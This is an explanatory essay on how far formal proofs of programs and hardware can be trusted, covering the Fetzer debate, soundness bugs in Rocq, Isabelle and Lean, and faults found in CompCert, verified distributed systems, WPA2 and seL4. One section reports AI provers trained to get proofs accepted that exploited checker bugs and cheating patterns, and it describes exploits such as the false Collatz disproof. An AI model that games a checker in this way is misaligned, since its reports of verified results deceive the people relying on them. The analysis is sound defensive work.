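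The evidence that Hoare held the view Fetzer attacked is mixed. Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer's quotation lacks the words "in any given environment". Vardi quotes another passage from the same paper, in which Hoare expected confidence in a program to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so Hoare allowed for physical breakdowns. But he also hoped that people would establish the correctness of the hardware with mathematical certainty, which is impossible on Fetzer's premises.

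The supposed straw man, that a proof can cover a physical machine, was easier to find outside the research literature. In September 1988, the month Fetzer's article appeared, RSRE held the VIPER symposium, whose registration form promised a proof about the chip itself.

### The comparison with applied mathematics

If Fetzer's argument showed that verification is pointless, it would also show that proving theorems is pointless in astronomy and bridge design, where people apply them to physical things. The logician Jon Barwise centred *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), his attempt to sort out the dispute, on this comparison. Applied mathematicians prove theorems about a model. If the model fits the thing it describes, the theorem corresponds to a fact about that thing. They usually cannot prove that the model fits, but they can have good evidence that it does. Barwise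 called the mistake of treating a model as the thing itself the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that Fetzer's opponents sometimes made it.

He also thought that models of computers are better than most models, because people build computers and understand fairly well how they work. Three of Fetzer's other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had made a similar point about logic gates. They granted that a physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that the difference is small and that anyone who denied all connection between the two would have to give up physical science as well.

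A short calculation shows how a proof can count as evidence about a machine. Suppose that every behaviour the model allows satisfies the specification, and that the proof of this is sound. The machine can then violate the specification only by doing something the model does not allow, so

probability of violating the specification ≤ probability of departing from the model.

An engineer who is 99 per cent sure the machine will stay within the model can be at least 99 per cent sure it will meet the specification. Without the proof, the engineer would also have to allow for design errors in the model. The 99 per cent figure has to come from tests and experience of the hardware, and may be hard to justify.

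Fetzer could accept most of this. In a later online exchange, he protested that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. In another letter to Communications of the ACM, he maintained that even flawless proofs cannot guarantee what will happen when computers control cruise missiles or deliver radiation therapy. By then the disagreement was largely about who had claimed that proofs could guarantee this.

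The comparison with engineering also shows why computers are a difficult case. Maurer had blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on designers who gave no thought to proving it would stand. De Millo and colleagues called this a distortion and said engineers still don't prove that bridges will stand. Engineers instead calculate from models, test their materials and add a safety margin. If the assumed strength of the steel is 2 per cent too high, the bridge will be slightly weaker than intended, and the margin will cover the difference.

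Software has no equivalent margin. As De Millo and colleagues stressed, changing a single bit can ruin a program. A small error in a model can likewise ruin a proof. The model behind the binary search was wrong only about very large sums, and that was enough to break the program. A verifier's model therefore has to be exactly right in the respects that matter, and perhaps nobody knows in advance which those are. Vardi cites Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploited differences between the logical description of a processor's instructions and how the chip carries them out.

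But the same lack of continuity also limits testing. Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), observes that an experienced driver can try out a car on an ordinary road and predict how it will handle a steep hill. A computer is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. De Millo and colleagues used the discontinuity of programs as an argument against proof, but it is also the best reason for wanting one, because a proof covers such cases if its model includes the conditions that cause them.

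Paulson replies that Fetzer's argument defeats only someone who would abandon testing. Some people did want that. McCarthy's draft gives the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. It also lists ways a verified program can still go wrong, including a broken machine, an incorrect manual, a faulty compiler and a specification that does not describe what the customer wanted. Running the program is one of the few ways to discover such faults, so McCarthy's list is a good argument against his goal. Gerwin Klein, one of the developers of seL4, told Paulson that they still test the code whose correctness the proof assumes, the configurations it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software.

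The model is most likely to fail when the specification concerns events outside the computer. McCarthy imagined a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification might require it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This requirement concerns the program's inputs and outputs, and a verifier can prove it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification might require that the aircraft land safely. Proving that requires a mathematical theory of sensors, radio links, pilots who may disobey, and aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy thought the proof would be ordinary applied mathematics within such a theory.

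Barwise was more worried about where the theory would come from. A model of the users might have to include their beliefs, their wishes and how quickly they can use a mouse, and he thought modelling a computer or the solar system was easy by comparison. Many faults in released programs, he wrote, come from situations the designers did not foresee, and a correct proof about the program does not prevent them.

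### Cohn's two descriptions

Verifiers accepted from Cohn much of the argument they had attacked when Fetzer made it. In her 1989 essay, Cohn wrote that people can observe and measure a chip but cannot apply logical reasoning to it, or to the intended behaviour, which exists in the designers' minds. Both can be described in a formal language, but nobody can prove that either description is accurate. A verifier proves a relation between two descriptions, one closer to the intention and the other closer to the chip.

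Cohn's account covers more than Fetzer's argument, which concerns only the gap between the program and the physical machine. It also includes the gap between the specification and what people want, which De Millo and colleagues had raised in 1979. She called the links at both ends "uncheckable", which is too strong if it means that no evidence can bear on them. She assumed otherwise in her own suggestions. She wanted more detailed models of devices, shorter and more readable specifications that people could judge more easily, and a common language so that designers, verifiers and manufacturers would all work from the same description.

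Cohn was received more warmly partly because she had done the VIPER proofs herself. McCarthy complained that Fetzer, like De Millo and colleagues, had relied on general philosophical and sociological considerations without engaging in detail with verification research. That complaint did not apply to Cohn, who described her remarks as cautious rather than pessimistic and wanted the research to continue. Both sides of the 1989 quarrel cited her with approval. The ten computer scientists recommended her second VIPER report, and Fetzer praised her essay, though he expressed surprise that she was among the Cambridge researchers who had rejected his analysis.

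Cohn's version was also more useful to buyers. She asked verifiers to state how detailed their models were, which features of the device they had left out and what operating conditions they had assumed. Verifiers can provide this information, and buyers can compare it. For VIPER, it would have shown that the formal proofs covered neither resets nor gates. Fetzer's argument applies equally to every program on every computer, so it cannot help a buyer tell a thoroughly verified chip from a badly verified one.

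Cohn was less optimistic about how much safety such proofs then provided. She said she was not an expert in reliability, but guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributed little to the reliability of a whole system, compared with its operators' training and teamwork and the condition of its mechanical parts. For very hazardous uses, she did not think a chip verified only at an abstract level was significantly safer than any other. Only a record of how verified systems have performed in use could show whether she was right.

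## How far can the programs that check proofs be trusted?

Machine checking moves the need for trust from the proof to the program that checks it. That program may have bugs, and checking it with a second program only raises the same question about the second one. The developers of proof assistants try to solve this problem by making the part that needs trust small enough for people to examine. This has worked fairly well for people who want to write correct proofs. Researchers have found dozens of faults that could let a proof assistant accept a false theorem, but these users are unlikely to run into most of them. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted is a harder case, because it may find such faults while searching for anything that passes.

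### Two ways to end the regress

Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, devised one answer in the 1970s for LCF, the proof program from which HOL and Isabelle descend. An earlier version had stored every step of every proof and ran out of memory. Milner wanted the program to discard the steps without letting anyone pass off an unproved statement as a theorem. He designed a programming language, ML, that allows protected types of data, and made *theorem* one of these types. Only the functions in the kernel can create a theorem, and each of them carries out a rule of the logic. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The ML compiler rejects code that would create a theorem any other way, so the rest of the system, including its proof search, has to call these functions.

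The other answer comes from the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath project began in the late 1960s. In this approach, the system writes out the whole proof as data, and a separate program checks it again. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if this checker can be simple enough for a skeptic to read, or to write their own. Rocq and Lean follow this approach. Their proofs take up more space than LCF's, but a skeptic does not have to trust the software that found them, or even the official kernel.

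Robert Pollack's 1990s essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* distinguishes two questions. The first is whether a file really contains a proof of the formal statement, which a doubter can settle by rechecking the file with a simple program. The second is whether the statement means what its readers think it means, which no checker can settle. Even the answer to the first question depends on ordinary evidence that people have read the short checking program, that others have written their own versions, and that the versions agree.

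### Dozens of faults in Rocq and a contradiction in Isabelle

The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) publish a list of its critical faults since version 8.0. The version 8.20 copy, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 repaired faults and six open ones. Most entries name the finder, and many estimate the risk. In 2008, Barras found and repaired a fault in the check on recursive definitions that had probably existed since version 5.10 in the 1990s. The developers thought it unlikely that anyone would trigger it by chance. The largest group, 19 faults, is in the components that compute the values of expressions inside proofs. Some of these components exist only to make checking faster.

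One of these faults affected types that a user defines by naming their members. The logic guarantees that members with different names are different, but in a type with more than about 255 members, a fast evaluator could treat two of them as equal. A user could also prove by ordinary logic that the two were different, producing a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A satirical Coq package listed on ecosyste.ms used this fault to prove False, the statement that is never true, until version 8.4.6 removed the fault.

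Rocq also has a separate checker, coqchk, which doesn't use the fast evaluators and so avoids many of their faults. In 2014 Tassi ran it on a large mathematical library and found that Coq was losing some consistency conditions when it saved files. The developers thought users could have triggered that fault by accident, which they rarely say of the other faults on the list. This discovery is good evidence for de Bruijn's approach, although a few of the listed faults also affected coqchk.

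New faults are still turning up. The proof checker Rocq requires a recursive function to call itself only on smaller arguments. Otherwise a user could define a number *n* as *n* + 1, from which 0 = 1 follows. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72703*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the check overlooked calls between functions defined together, and so accepted a term equal to itself plus one. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, recorded another fault for the Fedora operating system, whose developers issued repaired packages in October.

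Isabelle's rules for definitions once allowed a contradiction. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that a user could declare a truth value *c*, define a type *T* whose members are True and *c*, and then define *c* as the statement "*T* has two different members". If *c* is true, then *T* contains only True, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, then *T* contains both True and False, so *c* is true. Until the 2016 version, Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed circles that passed through a type. An independent checker that faithfully applied the old rules would also have accepted the contradiction, so a second implementation does not protect against this sort of mistake.

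### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's designers hoped to avoid Rocq's troubles by using a simpler kernel and several independent checkers, and nobody ever reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel. Several such reports about Lean 4 came in the summer of 2026. The best known began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

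Lean accepted the disproof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief developer, explained why in a postmortem that skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length:

1. A Lean user defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. The definition may put the new type inside an existing one, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.
2. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner part, "list of trees", with an auxiliary type that it generates for the purpose.
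3. Some types take a parameter that their members never use. Such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it.
4. Kumar's file had an ill-formed expression in that position. With it inside an accepted definition, the file could derive False, and from False the negation of the conjecture.

Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes the expression as trying to extract a component from a value whose type has no such component. Lean's developers based the test on this case so that anyone can try it on a checker.

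Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. An hour later the developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the expression it had skipped. No theorem written as ordinary Lean source code could have depended on the fault, because the software that translates source code for the kernel catches the bad expression. Kumar's file bypassed that software by sending its definition straight to the kernel.

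The file had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did examine the expression, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it, but Kumar's file passed a week-old version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the exploit needed two different bugs.

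Lean files can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes them, so a hostile file can interfere with the software around the kernel. For proofs from strangers, Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator, which exports the proof as data that cannot run code and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement. The developers acknowledged in Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 that comparator gave no protection against the Collatz fault. It did protect against another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes of 22 July 2026, hostile code could exploit that fault only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

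### What a small kernel depends on

In August, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's test of whether two expressions have the same value. The test never accepts a false equality, but it misses some true ones. To save time, the kernel stored its results and grouped equal expressions together. Once it had found *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, it would accept *a* = *c*, even if the test alone would have missed it. The new answer was true, but the kernel now gave different answers to the same question at different times. Lean's notes of August 2026 explain that a carefully built definition could use this discrepancy to prove False.

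A second way to get an invalid proof accepted relies on integer overflow, as the binary search bug did. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory, and with enough references the count overflows. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data and get it to accept a proof of False. This would have worked even if all the logical rules in the kernel were right. The developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases.

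Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the kernel. The security firm's researchers got Lean to accept a very short false proof of the theorem by exploiting a function that cuts pieces out of a text. According to Lean's notes of September 2026, the function's compiled version did not match its mathematical definition. A proof assistant's own code can therefore differ from the mathematical model of it. This matters most when a proof relies on running compiled code, as proofs that use Lean's *native_decide* command do, because the compiler then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

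Lean's developers say that Selsam's three faults need deliberately constructed input, and that people who check only their own code need not worry about them. That is reasonable for honest users. But because honest use is unlikely to trigger such faults, years of it are weak evidence that a checker will reject a false proof written to exploit them.

### Can a proof assistant verify itself?

A checker is a program, so developers can try to prove it correct. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its developers proved that its machine code can produce only valid theorems of its logic, which is much simpler than Lean's. Kumar's company uses Candle, so he had an interest in exposing a weakness in a rival system, but anyone could confirm the exploit by running it.

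The other two main projects are less complete. MetaRocq's developers proved in Rocq that a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic is correct. They left out the module system and assumed that the check on recursive functions, where one of the 2026 faults lay, was correct. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to verify Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean. Nested types, the feature that Kumar's file exploited, are one of the last areas not yet fully covered. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copied the kernel's method for such types, but the current version rejects the test.

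Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such projects can achieve. It shows that no consistent system of axioms can prove its own consistency if it covers ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. If a proof assistant's checker is sound, no one can use it to prove False, so its logic is consistent. Proving the checker sound would therefore also prove the logic consistent, which the proof assistant cannot do using only that logic.

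The theorem still allows a consistency proof that relies on a stronger assumption. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, did this in 2006 by adding an axiom to the logic. MetaRocq's developers assume that every computation in Rocq's logic ends, and consistency follows from that. The theorem also allows a proof that a program correctly applies a given set of rules, whether or not the rules are consistent. Such a proof would have caught the Collatz fault, which de Moura describes as an error in the implementation and not in Lean's underlying theory. Catching Isabelle's contradiction would have required a consistency proof, because the rules themselves were wrong.

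A logical system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence even if Gödel's theorem allowed one, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. People still have to judge whether the axioms are believable, and most mathematicians think those of well-studied logics are.

### Random tests for verification tools

Many verification tools have no small kernel, so their users have to trust that a large program is correct. One way to look for faults in these tools is fuzzing, which tests software on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. Donaldson (2026) recalls that researchers ran Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, on random programs from Csmith, a generator built to test compilers. They found fifty bugs, which Frama-C's developers fixed. Frama-C also exposed mistakes in Csmith, which had generated some programs with no defined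 meaning in C.

Donaldson and colleagues also tested commercial equivalence checkers, which engineers at chip companies use to confirm that a hardware design matches a description in a C-like language before they approve it for production. The researchers' program, Equifuzz, builds a complicated description that is known to be equivalent to a trivial design, say one that always outputs 7. If the checker reports that the two are not equivalent, it has failed to prove something true, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. But the checker's explanation often shows the wrong value it calculated, say 9. The researchers then have it try to prove that the complicated description always outputs 9, and if it succeeds, it has proved something false. They found several faults of both kinds in major commercial products, and the manufacturers have repaired them.

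These results show that tools in everyday industrial use can certify false statements, but they do not measure how often faulty chips have passed verification as a result. Donaldson is not entirely convinced that bugs in verification tools are as dangerous as people in the field suppose. If engineers are acting in good faith, a faulty design would pass only if it also triggered a bug that hid its error.

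### Provers trained to be accepted

Developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a proof and receives a reward when the checker accepts one, so training strengthens whatever leads to acceptance. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that one such prover, their DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had exploited a bug in Lean. The bug involved *apply?*, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful fact. The command sometimes reported success although no finished theorem had passed the kernel, and Lean failed to give its usual warning about missing steps. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* identifies at least three claimed solutions to competition problems that depended on this bug. The software around the kernel had wrongly treated the absence of a warning as acceptance, but the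 kernel itself had not accepted anything false. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale in another prover. It lists nine patterns of cheating in code that Lean compiled without errors. To catch them, the developers compared the structure of each submitted proof with the original problem.

A rough calculation shows why honest experience is a poor guide here. Suppose that each attempt at a theorem has a probability *p* of being a real proof and a probability *q* of passing through a fault. The share of accepted proofs that are false is then

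*q* / (*p* + *q*).

If *p* is one in a thousand and *q* is one in a million, about 0.1 per cent of the accepted proofs are false. For a much harder theorem, with *p* at one in ten million and the same *q*, about 91 per cent are false. False proofs would be concentrated among the hardest theorems, where a machine-checked proof would be most valuable. Training could raise *q*, because it rewards the model for every exploit that works.

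The same reasoning weakens the protection that a second checker gives. A false proof written in good faith would pass both programs only if it happened to trigger a fault in each, which is very unlikely if the faults are unrelated. A prover that searches for a proof both will accept can combine two unrelated bugs, as Kumar's file did. The faults may also be related, and nanoda accepted one of the false proofs that Selsam reported in August. Adding checkers still makes an exploit harder. Fifteen of the 19 programs now listed with the Collatz test reject it, and the only two that accept it are an old version of Lean's kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file.

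People disagree about how soon an AI prover might deceive experts. In December 2025 Rute (2025) told other Lean users that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. In September 2026 two verification specialists, Max and Thomas, announced a $256 bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but the flaw takes at least 48 hours to be found. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

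Max argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers found all the reported faults by looking for them or found some because a model was cheating in training. Thomas also expects more faults and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice. Exploits usually need unusual commands that are easy to search for, and they tend to fail when someone inspects the proof in a different way. For instance, writing out the bad definition in Kumar's file as ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

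The Collatz case supports Thomas up to a point, since everyone who reviewed the file could find the trick, and so could the AI model Claude. But a disproof of a famous conjecture makes readers suspicious. A false proof that software meets its specification would tell readers what they already expected, so they would have much less reason to look for a trick.

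## Where were the faults when verified systems failed?

When verified systems failed, the faults were mostly in unproved code or in assumptions about the machine and network the proved code ran on. Two studies, from 2011 and 2017, traced 24 faults in a verified compiler and three verified distributed systems. Sixteen were in code outside the proofs. Only three were in the tools that check proofs, and none of those was in the part that does the logical reasoning.

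### Random programs for eleven compilers

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one without warning. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, tried to rule this out by proving in Coq that its main stages preserve a program's behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing CompCert and ten ordinary compilers with Csmith, the generator of random C programs that also exposed faults in Frama-C.

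Each Csmith program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers translated the program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. This test requires programs with only one correct answer, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from generating them. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined, including signed addition that overflows, and allows more than one result in 52 other situations. Programs that depend on any of these can print different numbers when no compiler is at fault.

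The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert's silent mistranslations all came from its front end, an early stage that nobody had proved. Version 1.6, for example, got this comparison wrong:

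−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert's output made it false, as would happen if the compiler read −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. The researchers found five more bugs like it. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the rules for converting between integer types.

Two other bugs came from the proof's formal model of the PowerPC processor. For functions that needed a lot of memory, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has 16 bits for that number, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model did not include this limit. The damage was small because the assembler, which produces the final machine code, rejected the instruction.

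People called the whole compiler verified, but its proof did not cover the front-end code that had the bugs. In the PowerPC bugs, the model did not match the artifact.

In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster. They found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence for the proof, because they had tuned Csmith to stress those stages. But the programs Csmith generated contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the evidence does not cover the whole language. CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

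### Sixteen faults in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can keep working if one fails. The servers need a protocol for agreeing on the order of requests, and programmers often get these protocols wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, repeated and reordered network messages, simulated disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

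"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 faults. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the interface code that connects the proved program to the operating system, the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The researchers found none in the proved protocols, though they had searched for protocol faults specifically.

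The interface faults were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, but nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server crashed if a read from the network returned only part of a request. When it saved a new snapshot of its data, it also erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's servers sent updates to one another over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They were right about the theorem, but UDP, which they had chosen, does not behave that way.

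One of the eleven faults involved proved code. When a Verdi server rejoined the group after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran a function to list the missed requests. The function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. A tool had generated this function from verified Coq code, but the proof did not account for how much memory the function would need, so the fault was in the model. The other ten faults, like those in CompCert's front end, were in code that the proofs did not cover.

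IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Since networks sometimes repeat messages, a server could meet the specification and still add 2 to a counter when a customer asked it to add 1. IronFleet's program did filter out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed this but denied that it was a bug. They had known about the omission, and their definition of correctness did not include the requirement. The disagreement was about what the specification should have required, which no proof could settle. The other specification fault was in one of Chapar's example programs, where a check repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

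The tool faults could have been the most dangerous. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's output only as far as a line reporting the number of errors, and missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover in the IronFleet package did crash, because the developers had shipped a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Together, these two faults let the build program accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. A third fault made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. These are cases of a checker accepting a bad proof, but the mistakes, like the *apply?* bug in Lean, were in the software around the logical core.

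The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totalled only a few hundred lines, while each whole system had tens of thousands. Fonseca and colleagues therefore wrote tests for these parts alone, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 faults.

### How attackers got around two sound proofs about Wi-Fi

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks. Vanhoef noted in his slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), that apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on WPA2's opening exchange of messages, the four-way handshake, in more than a decade. KRACK did not contradict the proof, published in 2005, that the handshake gives the two devices a secret key, or other researchers' proof that the encryption is secure.

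WPA2 encrypts each packet of data by combining it with a keystream, a sequence of bits calculated from the key and the packet's number. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two sequences and gives 1 wherever they differ. A message *M* with keystream *K* becomes *M* ⊕ *K*. If a device uses the same keystream for two messages, anyone listening can combine the encrypted versions:

(*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

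The keystream cancels out, and a listener who knows or can guess one message can work out the other. The same key must therefore never encrypt two packets with the same number. The proofs about encryption assumed that this never happens, and KRACK makes it happen as follows:

1. A laptop and a Wi-Fi router exchange random numbers and calculate a fresh key.
2. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The laptop installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it, and sets its packet counter to zero.
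3. The laptop sends a fourth message to confirm, but an attacker positioned between the two devices blocks it.
4. The router receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
5. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero. Its next packets reuse old numbers, and therefore old keystreams.

The 2005 proof did not model the installation of the key. It showed that the key stays secret and that each device can confirm the other's identity, and both remained true during the attack. The attack worked without the attacker learning the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had examined the two together. The proofs therefore covered less than the claim "WPA2 is secure", which is about the combination.

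Green thought nobody had analysed the combination because doing so is hard. He also blamed the standards body, the IEEE, for vague specifications that outsiders could not easily obtain. One reader replied that combining the proofs would have been easy, and that it would have exposed the bug if the IEEE had insisted on it. Later events mostly support Green. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a repair and argued informally that it would work, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they found new versions of the attack that defeated both repairs.

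*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) was the first analysis detailed enough to reveal KRACK. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its mechanisms interact, so even a power-saving feature called sleep mode can affect security. The researchers modelled the handshake, key installation, sleep mode and encryption together, and allowed the attacker to exploit repeated packet numbers. Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, found the KRACK attacks when they left out the repairs. With certain later repairs in place, it proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake confirms the devices' identities. Informal reasoning had failed twice on this problem, so KRACK is also evidence for formal proof. However, the new proof is about the protocol's design, and individual devices can still have faults. Phones running Android 6, for instance,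 responded to the repeated message by installing an all-zero key.

### What seL4's proofs leave out

The developers of seL4 have proved more about their kernel than almost anyone else has proved about a program of its size. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), they describe proofs of three main kinds:

- Functional correctness, the proof that the C code meets its specification, rules out common faults such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
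- Integrity means that a program running on the kernel cannot change data without permission. If program A may only send messages to program B, then A can affect only itself, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running.
- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn anything about another program without permission.

seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs cover only RISC-V processors and some configurations of 32-bit ARM processors, according to the project's list of caveats. NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the seL4 team worked, noted that the confidentiality proof also required users to switch off direct memory access by devices and did not cover timing channels.

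A timing channel lets one program learn about another by measuring how long things take. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two programs share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts the other has been using, and this may reveal a secret such as an encryption key. The kernel's model has no clock that would show these timing differences. The confidentiality theorem holds only if the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and seL4 says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The integrity and correctness proofs do not need it.

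The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, revealed a gap that few people had expected between real processors and the models used in proofs. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, explain it with a two-line program that checks whether a position lies inside an array and, if so, reads the entry there. In a simple model of the processor, one can prove that the program never reads outside the array. But many processors save time by starting the read before they have finished the check. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache, and another program can detect the change. Models of memory also assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a second attack, row-hammer, an attacker can alter a cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours.

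Verifiers can then add the missing behaviour to their models. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that this extends the model but cannot show that it now includes everything important. They make an exception for narrow problems such as the arithmetic of an 8-bit adder, where a model can include every input.

Some assumptions are also much harder to find than those on seL4's published list. Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof by other researchers about isolation between programs on ARM processors. The proof relied on a model of the instructions that was about 7,000 lines long. ARM's manual leaves certain results unknown and allows them to vary from moment to moment, but the model represented them all by a single fixed value. The model could therefore be used to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false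 of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot thought this mismatch was probably harmless for the isolation proof, because ARM's manual forbids unknown results from revealing protected information, but the same model could be misleading when used to prove other theorems.

Murray, who had worked on seL4's confidentiality proof, and van Oorschot worried about what the public takes a proof to mean. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The count is crude, since it would include pages denying that seL4 is unhackable. But many writers had evidently not taken in the developers' own explanation of why their proofs don't guarantee either property, even though it was the second result in a search for seL4's proofs.

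### Attacks on a helicopter in flight

The best-known practical test of seL4 came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In 2013 its programme on secure military vehicles hired professional attackers, known as a Red Team, to break into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks. The Red Team quickly took over its computers and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

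Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they used seL4 to divide the software into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The designers expected the Linux partition to have weaknesses and relied on seL4 to confine any intruder to it.

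The Red Team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt system and failed. In February 2017 they attacked again during a flight with test pilots on board, using malicious camera software and an infected USB stick. They had all the code and documentation, and the defenders had given them full control of the camera's partition. They compromised some subsystems but could not interfere with the flying. DARPA (2025) reports that the pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary version and that nobody has yet hacked the system. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to attack the programme's research quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that they had failed too.

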